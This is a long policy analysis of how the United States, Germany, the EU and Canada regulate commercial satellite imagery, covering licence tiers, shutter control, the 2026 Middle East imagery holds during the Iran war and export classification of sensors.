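The standard conditions are mostly administrative. Operators must report launches, malfunctions and insolvency within seven days, confirm every October that the facts in their licence are still true, and admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice. If a government asks for unenhanced data on its own territory, the operator must offer it on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids it. Only one standard condition restricts images of a particular country, Israel.

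Tier 2 adds limited-operations directives, the orders used to impose shutter control. Operators must be able to obey one at any time, so they must encrypt their links to the satellite and keep a contact person available. Before imaging another spacecraft in enough detail that it covers at least three pixels by three, they must also get its owner's written consent and give five days' notice.

Tier 1 operators don't have to obey such orders, because foreign companies could continue to sell comparable data.

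Only Tier 3 systems can receive temporary conditions written for the individual operator, such as limits on how often a satellite may photograph a place or on night images of certain regions. Each condition can last up to a year from when the government first receives data good enough to judge what the system can do. Commerce can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. After that, it can stay in force only if the Secretary of Defense or State personally requests it.

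### How a system changes tier

The licensing office publishes a list of the best data that foreign suppliers sell, as a starting point for separating Tier 1 from the other tiers. The Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization* provides for updating the thresholds at least quarterly. Suppose an American company operates a black-and-white camera with a ground sample distance of 0.35 metres. In 2021 the best foreign images came from South Korea at 0.40 metres, while an American system offered 0.25 metres, so the camera would probably have been in Tier 2. By mid-2023 French and Chinese satellites offered 0.30 metres, which would move the camera to Tier 1. Its operator would no longer have to obey limited-operations directives, although the camera could still photograph the same bases in the same detail.

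Radar needs a more complicated measure because a radar image can be sharp but noisy. NOAA calculates how many bits of information a radar records for each square metre of ground, and treats two systems as comparable if their results are within 25% of each other. For the most detailed type of radar, the best foreign figure was 51 in 2021 and 115 in 2023, the latter taken from a sales brochure from the Finnish company ICEYE. An American radar at 100 would have had nearly twice the best foreign figure in 2021, but would have been comparable to the best foreign system in 2023.

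NOAA uses only public sources to set its thresholds, so the thresholds depend partly on companies' advertising claims. Companies can exaggerate, or advertise a product that they deliver only to favoured customers. NOAA does exclude data that people cannot readily buy. It left out India's Cartosat-3, which records details as fine as 0.25 metres, because access to its images was "very constrained". If India began selling those images freely, NOAA would have reason to loosen the American threshold.

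Companies can also send NOAA a form with evidence that a foreign rival has caught up. In a 2025 paperwork notice, NOAA estimated that the form takes ten minutes to complete. American operators have a reason to fill it in, but nobody has a similar reason to report that a foreign supplier has gone out of business or stopped selling to the public.

Commerce can move a licensed system only to a lower-numbered, less restrictive tier, unless the operator asks for a change that makes the system more capable. Satellogic, for example, began in Argentina, and in 2021 its Aleph-1 satellites set the foreign benchmark for colour images. It later planned a move to Delaware to win more government and commercial contracts, and Payload's *Satellogic Wins NOAA License* reports that it obtained an American licence. Its data then no longer counted as coming from an unlicensed supplier. If no other foreign company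 matched it, a new American applicant with the same capability would belong in Tier 2, while an older licensee would remain in Tier 1.

The number of Tier 2 licences fell from six in 2021 to one in mid-2023, although officials who designed the 2020 rule had mentioned a large number of them as one sign of success. Over the same period, the share of licences under which the government could issue limited-operations directives fell from 33% to 24%. These shares count licences, not satellites, and the most capable systems are still subject to the directives because they are in Tier 3.

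### The conditions that lapsed in 2023

The 2020 rule took effect on July 20, 2020, and the first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit on July 19, 2023. The Office of Space Commerce then removed 39 of them, including every temporary condition on X-band radar, the type used for the sharpest radar images, and some limits on repeat visits and on imaging objects in space. For certain kinds of imagery that had been restricted worldwide, operators could now cover all but "less than 1%" of the Earth's surface. The excluded area could still be large, since 1% of the surface is about 5 million square kilometres, more than the area of the European Union.

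A few conditions stayed at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must confirm each one every year. Commerce did not say what they restricted or whom they applied to.

This was the first test of whether the expiry dates would hold, and they mostly did. An unnamed Commerce official quoted in Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* (2023) said the result showed a healthy process. Under the 2006 rule, a company had to persuade officials to remove a condition, whereas now a Cabinet secretary had to ask personally to keep one. The public record does not show why so many conditions lapsed. The Pentagon may have found other ways to protect its secrets, or its staff may not have thought the remaining risks were worth the secretary's time.

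Foreign competition may also have played a part. On July 17, 2023, two days before the conditions expired, officials looked up the ICEYE brochure that led NOAA to raise its radar threshold. But the Office of Space Commerce gave the three-year limit as its reason for removing the conditions, and still described the affected systems as unmatched.

Umbra, a California radar operator, was one company that benefited. On August 7, the day Commerce announced the changes, Umbra (2023) released a radar image with a resolution of 16 centimetres, which it called the sharpest commercial satellite image ever published. The company credited the end of its licence conditions, and Breaking Defense's report supports this. Umbra's satellites could already record such images, but the company was not allowed to sell them. If an image's resolution was finer than 25 centimetres, Umbra could sell the detailed signal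 data behind it only to the US government. SpaceNews (2023) also gives 25 centimetres as the earlier limit. The change therefore gave customers data that existing satellites could already collect.

The rule had also caused practical problems. A radar's resolution varies with the angle between the satellite and the ground, so some images came out slightly finer than 25 centimetres by accident. Umbra then had to keep the signal data for those images apart from the data it could sell to everyone. A resolution cap may be awkward to apply when resolution varies from one image to the next.

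Within weeks, Umbra also added 25-centimetre images, with the newly permitted signal data, to a free public collection whose licence lets anyone use them with credit. Data of this kind had previously been limited to the US government.

No public evidence shows that the removals harmed security, but a military that suffered such harm would have good reason to keep it quiet. In its 2024 briefing, the Office of Space Commerce still listed the rule's effects on industry and the national security agencies as open questions. The 2023 episode is good evidence that expiry dates can remove old restrictions, but much weaker evidence that removing them was safe.

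### Germany's check on each sale

Germany took a different approach in the Bundestag's *Satellite Data Security Act* (2007), which covers systems that can produce especially detailed data, as defined by a government ordinance. Under the ordinance, quoted in Planet Labs' *Satelliten-Lizenzierung in Deutschland* (2026), a system falls under the act if it can resolve 2.5 metres or less in ordinary images, 3 metres or less in radar images, or 5 metres or less in heat images. For sensors with more than 49 colour channels, the threshold is 10 metres.

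Germany licenses operators and sellers separately. An operator must show that it is reliable, produce the satellite's commands inside Germany, and protect them with methods approved by the federal information security agency. Staff with access to the control equipment or the data must pass a security check, and the operator must keep a record of its commands for at least five years. Unlike those in Part 960, these requirements do not depend on whether a foreign company sells the same images.

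A seller must then check whether each request is sensitive, based on the type of sensor, the detail of the image, the place it shows, its age and the ground station that will receive it. If the request is not sensitive, the seller can deliver the data without approval. Otherwise it needs a permit from BAFA, the federal export control office. For example, a satellite's month-old image of a Spanish olive grove might pass, while a new half-metre image from the same satellite of a base where German troops are stationed might need a permit.

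The German Aerospace Center's *SatDSiG* (2021) describes the rules for the check as a set of algorithms, threshold values and lists, so a computer could do much of the work. This weakens Planet's objection that checking every image is too heavy a burden for a company that delivers terabytes a day. The act also provides for collective permits, which can reduce the number of separate applications. Planet's complaint about delay is stronger, because a customer who wants to watch a new area may have to wait for a permit while a foreign competitor delivers at once.

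Planet is an interested party because it is opening a satellite factory in Berlin and may want to license satellites in Europe. It proposes lowering the threshold for ordinary images from 2.5 metres to 25 centimetres, which would exempt the 30-centimetre images now on the market. It also proposes replacing the sensitivity check with a list of banned customers. That would speed up sales but lose the act's main advantage, which is that a seller can refuse a harmful image to an otherwise acceptable customer.

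The act also covers more than Part 960 does, because it defines data as the sensor's signals and everything derived from them, however much they have been processed. A seller therefore cannot avoid the check by turning an image of an airfield into a map of parked aircraft. Read literally, the definition could include an AI model that the seller trained on the images. But the act controls data only until someone first passes it on, so it would not stop a customer from training a model on images bought legally.

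Canada also has a licensing law. *A Comparative Review of the Satellite Remote Sensing* (Kim, 2020) lists Canada among five countries with a separate statute for satellite data. The foreign minister issues the licences, and both the foreign and defence ministers can order an operator to interrupt its service. Canada has no equivalent of Tier 1, which exempts operators from such orders because of foreign competition.

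### Whether the test can only loosen controls

Critics can fairly object that the American test only loosens limits. Whenever a foreign company sells a sharper image, American companies gain the right to match it with few conditions, and Part 960 offers no way to tighten their licences if that foreign company later leaves the market. The expiry dates also loosen limits. They let American companies move ahead of foreign ones after three years at most, unless a secretary intervenes, and foreign companies then have a reason to catch up.

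The loosening can also spread between countries. When Planet asked German lawmakers to relax their thresholds in 2026, its evidence included the American licensing office's list of foreign satellites. The German act makes some allowance for data already on sale abroad, so sales in each country can justify looser rules in the other. Each government may be right that its own limit has little effect, even though both would be safer if they both kept their limits.

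Commerce replies that strict limits move business abroad without keeping the images secret. The radar example supports the point about secrecy, since American companies were limited to 0.5-metre images while 0.24-metre images were on sale elsewhere. The evidence that companies leave is weaker. Commerce wrote in 2020 that some operators had "arguably" set up overseas because of US rules, but didn't say how many. The number of licensees rose from 68 to 75 between 2020 and 2024, which fits the claim that lighter rules attract business. But the number of new licences fell over those years, and Satellogic said it moved to win contracts.

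Commerce also wants companies to choose the United States so that they remain under US authority. This argument is weaker for Tier 1 operators, because Commerce can inspect them and punish them for breaking their licences but cannot order them to stop distributing images of a war zone.

Part 960 compares satellites' unenhanced data, without counting what software can extract from it. Two satellites with the same detail and timing can therefore fall in the same tier even if one company's AI finds aircraft in its images within minutes and the other company delivers only pictures. AI can also make 3-metre images more useful to an army without moving the system to a stricter tier. A test based on what buyers can learn from the data would capture these differences, but officials would find it harder to apply than a list of resolutions.

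On balance, Commerce has the better argument about permanent limits on detail. If a buyer can get an equally sharp and timely image from France, forbidding an American company to sell one costs the company business and protects very little. The argument is less convincing for temporary orders, because a foreign supplier may be slower, refuse the same customer, or agree to join a restriction, as France's SPOT did in the Gulf War. In those cases an order to American companies could still help, even though their images are not unique.

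A better rule would therefore keep the duty to obey temporary orders for every operator whose images are detailed enough to be militarily useful, as Canada does, and use foreign availability only to decide on lasting limits. The main drawback is that Tier 1 operators would have to maintain encryption and a contact person, and customers would have to accept that deliveries might stop in a crisis, which might lead some to choose a foreign supplier. Commerce could also check foreign companies' claims by ordering sample images, and give licensees notice before moving them to a stricter tier when a foreign source disappears. Germany has the opposite problem. Its thresholds date from 2008 and now cover many ordinary commercial satellites, but crossing one leads to a check rather than a ban, so an outdated threshold mainly adds delay and paperwork.

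## Restricting images of particular places and times

A satellite licence sets what a company may normally collect and sell. The United States has also found four ways to restrict images of a particular place or period. Congress limited the detail of images of Israel. Licence conditions let officials order a company to stop collecting or selling images of an area for a time, a power known as shutter control. In 2001 the Pentagon bought the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan so that nobody else could have them. In 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, American companies withheld images of much of the Middle East without any known order to do so. That restriction lasted for months and is the best evidence so far of how withholding images affects an enemy and everyone else.

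### Four instruments

The limit on Israel comes from the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment. Since 1997 it has barred American companies from distributing images of Israel that are more detailed than those foreign companies sell. No other US law restricts images of a single country, according to Kruczek's *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (2026), a history by a radar analyst and former Air Force major. For more than two decades the limit was 2 metres, at which an analyst could see buildings but could not tell a tank from a truck. In 2020 NOAA lowered it to 0.4 metres. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide now covers about 150 pixels, up from about 6.

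Because the amendment compares American images with foreign ones, the limit should loosen as foreign satellites improve, but an official has to notice the improvement and change the number. By 2012, Europe's Airbus and South Korea's KOMPSAT satellites were supplying images of Israel sharper than 2 metres. NOAA didn't change the limit until 2020, when it acknowledged that 12 companies in eight countries already did better. In the years between, the limit kept sharper images of Israel only from customers who bought from American companies.

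Shutter control is temporary and can apply anywhere. The US government's authority to impose it comes from a 1992 law and the licences that companies accept under that law. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used shutter control. If it did, the 2020 licensing rule would limit the restriction to the "smallest area" and the "shortest period necessary", and only operators in the two stricter licence tiers would have to obey.

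A newspaper would find a shutter-control order hard to fight. The First Amendment to the US constitution makes it very difficult for the government to stop a newspaper from printing something it already has, but a shutter-control order would go to the satellite company, and the newspaper would never receive the picture. Because officials have never issued such an order, no court has decided whether that difference would make one lawful under the First Amendment.

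The Pentagon restricted images of Afghanistan by buying them. On October 7, 2001, the day American air strikes began, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (now the NGA) bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with one-metre resolution. Kruczek puts the initial price at just over $1.9 million. An executive of Space Imaging, which operated Ikonos, called the deal "a wonderful business transaction", while Reporters Without Borders called it "disguised censorship". There was little basis for a legal challenge, because the seller had agreed to the deal and profited from it. The contract ran out within months, after the opening phase of the war. The deal worked because no other company sold images that detailed. During the Gaza war in 2023, the defence analyst Todd Harrison pointed out that so many companies now sell images that buying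 them all would be difficult.

In voluntary withholding, a company chooses to delay or refuse images, usually under the terms of its customer contracts. No official has to sign anything. A customer could sue if its contract promised the images, and a publisher could argue that a government "request" was really a threat. But the publisher would need evidence of the threat, and neither the company nor the government has much reason to provide it.

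| Instrument | Legal basis | Trigger | Duration | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on detail over Israel | Act of Congress, applied through licences | None; it always applies | Until NOAA finds that foreign images are sharper | Evidence of what foreign companies sell |
| Shutter control | Licence conditions under the 1992 law | Officials find a threat to national security | The shortest period necessary | A free-speech claim that no court has yet decided |
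| Exclusive purchase | An ordinary contract | An agency decides to buy | The term of the contract | Very little, since the seller agreed |
| Voluntary withholding | The company's terms of sale | The company decides, with or without a request | As long as the company likes | A customer's contract claim, or proof of government coercion |

The Pentagon paid for its 2001 imagery blackout, so someone had to decide at each renewal whether it was still worth the money. When a company withholds images voluntarily, its customers go without them and the government needs no budget for the restriction.

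### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

The supply of American satellite images of the Middle East had begun to shrink before the war, with the halt to orders that GAO recorded in February. But when the war began on February 28, Planet was still delivering images to customers with almost no delay. On March 2 CNN published a satellite image of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike.

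On March 6 Planet put a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and neighbouring conflict zones, to protect allied and NATO personnel. The delay did not apply to Iran, according to the notice quoted in an AFP report on Space War. Customers could therefore still get new images of damage from American and Israeli bombing there without the delay, but had to wait for images of damage from Iranian attacks in the Gulf.

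Within days Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and to nearby allied bases. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) dates the notice to March 9, but Columbia Journalism Review dates it to March 11. Planet said it made the decision independently after consulting experts inside and outside government.

On April 4 Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region, as the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do. The hold covered images dating back to March 9, and Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended, as Shakil reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Planet would still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest, under what it called a "managed access model" (The Wire, 2026). Kruczek notes that this applied to the company's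 coarser daily images as well as its sharpest ones, and that Planet did not say who would decide what was in the public interest.

Vantor set its own limits on who could order new images, or buy existing ones, of areas where US and allied forces were operating or that their enemies were targeting. It also slowed its release of free images to news organisations. Capella Space and ICEYE, which operate radar satellites, did not answer reporters' questions about their policies.

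A ceasefire began on April 8, four days after the indefinite hold. The strictest measure was therefore in force for only a small part of the first phase of the war:

| In force from | Delay on Planet's images | Days of fighting before the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | None | 6 |
| March 6 | 96 hours, Iran excluded | 3 |
| March 9 | 14 days, Iran included | 26 |
| April 4 | Indefinite, reaching back to March 9 | 4 |

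It is less clear how the hold ended. SatNews, a trade publication, reported on July 5 that Planet had quietly reopened its Middle East archive, but named no source. A few days later the United States resumed its attacks. Access was still incomplete in the autumn. On October 6 the reseller Apollo Mapping told clients in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that for six months it had been unable to deliver sharp images of some zones, including a few in Europe and North America. It added that the zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks. Apollo sells images from several companies, so these restrictions were not necessarily Planet's.

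More reports followed in November. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a New York Times opinion video, described a blackout lasting much of the year. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) said it had spread to Gaza and Lebanon, including areas where no US forces are officially stationed. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) on November 29 and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) on December 2 presented the restrictions as current news. Both rely on the New York Times, however, and Militarnyi adds that Planet had partly restored access by the time the video came out. Neither dates any new restriction, so they are poor evidence that companies tightened their controls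 again.

### Requests from the largest customer

Several writers call the episode shutter control, but no legal order is known to have required the restrictions. Three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The Washington Post reported that Vantor and Planet had both complied with government requests (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*, 2026). The agencies involved declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Vantor may also have restricted its images without being asked.

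Officials have not explained why they made a request instead of issuing an order, but a request had clear advantages for them. An order would have had to be limited to the smallest area and shortest time the threat allowed, while Planet's hold covered a whole region with no end date. An order also would not have applied to the many operators in Tier 1, and a company or newspaper could have challenged it.

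Companies have reasons to agree. Ballinger says in the video that pressure from the US government carries weight because it is "their biggest customer". The government can decline the yearly options in its imagery contracts with Planet, Vantor and BlackSky. Planet's revenue in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year was a record $81.3 million, and defence and intelligence work was its fastest-growing business. A company in that position could worry about refusing even if nobody threatened it. Investors did not seem to mind the hold. Kruczek reports that Planet's share price rose by more than 16% in the days around the announcement.

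The practice is also older than the Iran war. Planet and Vantor both delayed or limited images of Gaza after October 2023. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory that Russia might use. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told Columbia Journalism Review that the 2026 restrictions were "business as usual" except that the public knew about them. The length and extent of the 2026 restrictions were new, though.

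Congress may make the government's leverage over satellite companies more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. If the plan puts requirements to withhold images into contracts, those requirements could bind companies whose licences exempt them from shutter control. Having them in writing would at least make it possible to limit them and to check whether officials kept to the limits.

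### The European delay

Images remained available from other sources when American companies chose to limit theirs. Airbus continued to sell images of the war zone, and journalists could buy a single sharp picture for a few hundred dollars. The European Union continued to publish images from its Sentinel satellites for free.

On May 26, during the ceasefire, the United States asked the EU to delay releasing some of its satellite images. The EU agreed on July 13, in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). It now releases Sentinel-1 radar images and Sentinel-2 images of a particular area in the Gulf of Oman 24 hours after the satellites record them. The decision gives the area's coordinates, which enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometres of open sea and no land.

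A one-day delay makes images much less useful for locating ships. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in 24 hours, and the area is about 450 kilometres across, so a ship in a day-old image may have left it. The same delay would not protect an air base, which does not move. Scientists and most journalists lose little by waiting a day, but a company that tracks tankers for oil traders may lose a great deal.

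The EU's procedure was slow but open. A 2021 decision allows the Council to give such instructions when the security of the EU or its members is at risk. The EU's foreign policy chief must first propose the measure and assess its impact, and national representatives may give an opinion. The process took 48 days from the American request, far too long for an emergency. But anyone can read who asked for the delay, why the EU agreed and which images it affects, whereas Planet's customers had only the company's emails. The EU set no end date for the delay, which is a weakness, and *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman* (2026) confirms that it set no review date either.

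The delay also shows that the United States can sometimes influence foreign suppliers. As with SPOT in the Gulf War, an American request was enough, this time to delay images from two of the most widely used free sources. China is unlikely to grant such a request.

### What Iran could see

Washington Post reporters provided the best public test of the restrictions when they tried to count the damage that Iran had done to American bases. They could no longer get recent images from Planet, so they used pictures that Iranian state-affiliated media had posted online.

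The reporters matched 128 of the Iranian images to places on the ground. They compared each with free 10-metre images from Sentinel-2, and with sharper ones from Planet where they could get them. They accepted 109 as authentic and left out the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign that anyone had altered any of the 128. They also found 10 damaged structures in Planet's images that the Iranian pictures did not show. In all, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. The true number is probably higher, because when the reporters had no sharp image for comparison, they counted one structure even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several.

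Sentinel-2's images are too coarse for finding most of this damage, but the reporters could use them to check it because the Iranian pictures had already shown where to look. A restriction on sharp images is therefore easier to get around when someone else, even an enemy, publishes a few of them.

Iran evidently had sharp, recent pictures of American bases while American companies were withholding theirs, but this does not prove that it used such pictures to guide its attacks. An image of a burnt hangar was taken after the strike, and 95% of the items on the Post's list were structures, which an attacker can locate with an old image or a map. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told the Post that US planners had underestimated how much targeting intelligence Iran had gathered on fixed sites in advance. A delay that began in March could not restrict images that companies had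 sold in earlier years.

Iran had several possible sources of satellite images. Its one high-resolution imaging satellite, Khayyam, came from Russia in 2022. Images that Iran has released suggest that the satellite has a resolution of about 0.7 metres, according to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*. The article says it is "highly likely" that Russia also gave Iran images, and that Iran obtained commercial ones through China. The Post had earlier reported that Russia supplied intelligence for attacks on US forces. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies, including MizarVision, for providing Iran with satellite images. Much of The Space Review's account of how Iran used these sources is inference, since neither Iran nor its suppliers have described that use.

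As of May 2026, Columbia Journalism Review had found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. A customer in another country could still have passed images on without leaving a public trace, and specialists told Reuters that Iran might obtain commercial images this way. The companies acted on that possibility, and their restrictions may have closed the route, but nobody has shown publicly that Iran had used it.

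### How long a delay needs to be

The military case for some delay is strong. Armed forces use commercial images to plan attacks. By March 2025, during the war with Russia, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had reportedly obtained more than 4,700 radar images of enemy positions and used nearly 1,800 of them to prepare strikes (GeoGarage, 2025). Images can also arrive quickly. *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Vantor delivered 30-centimetre-resolution images within minutes. An enemy with that service could find a parked aircraft, launch a drone before the aircraft moved, and check within the hour whether the drone had hit.

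The right delay therefore depends on the target. A four-day delay protects a missile battery that changes position every night, but not one that has stayed in place for a week. No practical delay is long enough to protect a building.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, welcomed Planet's openness about its policy but thought that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. Comparing the two policies supports his view. Planet was already withholding every image less than 14 days old, so the indefinite hold could deny Iran only older ones.

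Old images still have some military value. In late March, when the 14-day delay was in force, an Iranian attack hit a US E-3 Sentry early-warning aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The aircraft had repeatedly parked in the same unprotected spot, and two-week-old images could have revealed this pattern if it had begun by the time they were taken. Old images can also show which radars have not been repaired, and they remain useful for training a model to recognise aircraft.

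None of this justifies withholding images of a whole region indefinitely. Officials could have delayed images of particular bases for longer and released the rest after two weeks. Commanders can also break the habit by parking the aircraft somewhere else. General Chance Saltzman, who leads the US Space Force, accepted in April that commanders would have to adapt to being seen, and wanted war games to include the enemy's use of commercial images. Armed forces can take these steps whether or not foreign companies cooperate.

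Lair suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment than with targeting. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Vantor who co-founded a non-profit satellite venture, was also sceptical of the official reason. Neither has direct evidence of officials' motives, but the images that the government asked companies to withhold could have shown the public how much damage its bases had suffered.

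### The Minab school strike

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Foreign reporters could not reach the site, and Iran had cut off most communications.

*Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), published by the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes how investigators at the BBC, Bellingcat, the New York Times and the Washington Post combined satellite images with videos. The images showed that a precision weapon had hit the school, and the videos helped identify the missile as a Tomahawk, which pointed to the United States. Planet's sharp images also allowed the BBC to examine several strikes on a military base next to the school. CBS News used the images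 to show that the attack had destroyed buildings inside the base, which made a mistaken strike on the school more plausible. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible, although in May the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that the inquiry was still open.

The journalists could work quickly only because Planet had not yet restricted images of Iran. If the 14-day delay had applied from the start, they would have waited until March 14 for the first picture of the damage. Under the April policy, they would have had to request the picture from Planet, which would have had to decide whether releasing an image that embarrassed its largest customer was in the public interest.

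Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said a two-week delay mainly makes investigators less certain. They can still publish, but must qualify their findings until they can see the site. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, was more worried about the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when governments offer competing accounts and people make up their minds. A correction two weeks later reaches fewer of them. But the delay hardly matters for a war crimes inquiry that takes years, as long as the images are eventually released.

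Other sources filled part of the gap. Bellingcat used a tool that detects damaged buildings in Sentinel-1's free radar data. A team working for New Lines Magazine used weather satellites to trace smoke from burning oil depots in Tehran, and bought sharper images from Airbus. Reuters found a suspected oil spill near Iran's main export terminal in free European images. These methods suit large events such as fires, spills and the destruction of whole districts, but are much less useful for a single building. In Gaza, Ballinger's team had combined free European images with sharp American ones to monitor destruction since 2023. Losing the American images made it harder to tell what a destroyed building had been or what kind of weapon had hit it. The restrictions also made it harder to monitor Iran's nuclear programme and to judge what displaced people needed.

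Selective release can also bias what the public learns. In the early weeks of the war Vantor published some sharp images of the region, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. The images were genuine, but anyone who saw only these would have learned much more about American successes than American losses. Releasing images case by case, as Planet did from April, risks the same bias even if the company's staff try to be fair, whereas a delay that applies equally to every image of an area avoids it.

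### The case that the restrictions worked

Kelevitch, a space analyst, argued in SpaceNews that shutter control had worked and that this should worry the imagery industry more than anyone else. Much evidence supports the claim that it worked, if that means the images disappeared. The US government got its largest commercial suppliers to withdraw from a war zone for months, at no cost to itself and without a court case. Kelevitch (2026) points out in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the best-known count of damage to US bases had to rely on photographs published by the enemy.

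Foreign companies did not replace everything at once. ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) reports that European suppliers lacked the near-real-time service of the larger American operators. That service matters most for hitting moving targets. A state with Russian and Chinese help could manage without it, but a militia that had to buy its images openly might not. The restrictions may therefore have protected US forces from such groups even if they did little against Iran, though nobody has published evidence either way.

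Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, disagrees. He says that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the places that American companies had stopped showing. An enemy can then still get the data, while journalists and aid groups may lose it. O'Connell and Kelevitch can both be right, because O'Connell is describing what Iran could obtain and Kelevitch is describing what American companies would supply.

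A better test would compare Iran's success against movable targets, such as aircraft and missile batteries, in the first week of the war with its success after the delays began. The Pentagon probably has the necessary records, but the comparison would still be difficult because US commanders moved most personnel away from the exposed bases at the start of the war, and air defences were using up their interceptors at the same time. On the public evidence, the 96-hour and 14-day delays were reasonable precautions with an unknown benefit. The indefinite hold is much harder to justify, because it extended the restriction only to older images and began four days before a ceasefire.

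The restrictions have also given customers a reason to leave American operators. Energy traders, insurers and shipping companies turned to European operators when the American images stopped. The EU's own delay has since weakened those operators' claim to be an independent alternative. If enough customers switch, the next American request will keep fewer images off the market.

Gulf governments drew a similar lesson after losing access to images of their own territory during a war. The United Arab Emirates already had radar satellites, five of which were fully operational by June 2026. In August Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have imaging satellites. Kelevitch doubts that this makes them independent. The Emirati satellites were a joint project with Finland's ICEYE, which is subject to EU export controls, and Chinese rockets launched all of Pakistan's.

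## Classifying sensors, software and data for export

A satellite licence binds the company that collects images, while export controls apply to items such as a camera, a sonar set, a program that finds aircraft, or the technical information needed to make any of these. Classifying an item for export means deciding which entry of a control list, if any, covers it, and so whether its owner needs a licence to send it abroad. US lists describe sensors precisely but contain almost nothing about the pictures that sensors take. The government has twice extended the lists to AI, with one entry for software that analyses satellite images and another for the weights of large models, but neither is still in force.

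### How an exporter classifies an item

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Department of Commerce, runs the main US rules for dual-use items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter works through five questions:

1. Which regulations apply? The exporter checks the State Department's munitions list first. If that list describes the item, State's rules apply and the Commerce list does not matter. Otherwise the EAR cover nearly everything in the United States, and everything of US origin elsewhere, apart from some exclusions.
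2. Does an entry match? Each entry has a code. In 6A003, the entry for cameras, 6 stands for sensors and lasers and A for equipment. D would mean software and E would mean technology. An item that matches no entry is EAR99.
3. What is the reason for control? Common ones are national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism.
4. Where is the item going? For most entries, a chart shows which countries need a licence for each reason.
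5. Does an exception apply? Some exceptions cover shipments below a set value, for example, or the US government's own use.

The order of review matters because an item can fit several entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Order of Review* gives the entries for spacecraft and for former munitions priority over all others and puts EAR99 last. EAR99 items can still need a licence if the buyer, use or destination is prohibited.

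Many entries cover parts or software "specially designed" for something. The definition has two halves, informally called "catch", which covers parts made for a listed item, and "release", which excludes those that also have ordinary uses. A standard screw, for example, does not need a licence just because it is used in a satellite. An exporter who is unsure can ask the bureau for a ruling.

US export controls also apply to foreign products that contain enough controlled US hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the usual threshold at 25% of the product's value, or 10% for the few destinations under the tightest restrictions. For example, a German company may need US permission to sell a drone in India if US thermal cameras that need a licence for India make up 30% of the drone's price.

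### Sensors on the list

Most sensor entries describe something an engineer can measure or test:

| Item | Entry | One of the tests | What the test separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooled thermal camera | 6A003 | More than 9 frames per second | Smooth video from a slow series of stills |
| Sonar for finding objects | 6A001 | Transmits below 10 kilohertz | Long-range sonar from most fish finders |
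| Uncrewed underwater vehicle | 8A001 | Can set its own course without live human help | Autonomous vehicles from steered ones |
| Imaging satellite | 9A515 or the munitions list | Width of the telescope | Moderate detail from very fine detail |

The thermal camera test uses frame rate as a proxy for military use. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 1.9 metres between frames at 9 frames per second, but only 0.6 metres at 30. The slower camera can still find a lost hiker or a leaking pipe, but a gunner would struggle to follow a vehicle with it.

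Thresholds that took effect in 2017 put satellites with telescopes wider than 0.5 metres on the munitions list. They use width because it limits the detail a telescope can resolve. The smallest gap it can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength of light, times the distance to the ground, divided by the telescope's width. For green light and a half-metre telescope 500 kilometres up, that comes to 0.67 metres. The list controls the hardware, which an official can measure before the satellite leaves the factory, but the detail of the images also depends on how the operator uses it. The operator can later fly the satellite lower, and at 250 kilometres the same telescope resolves 0.34 metres.

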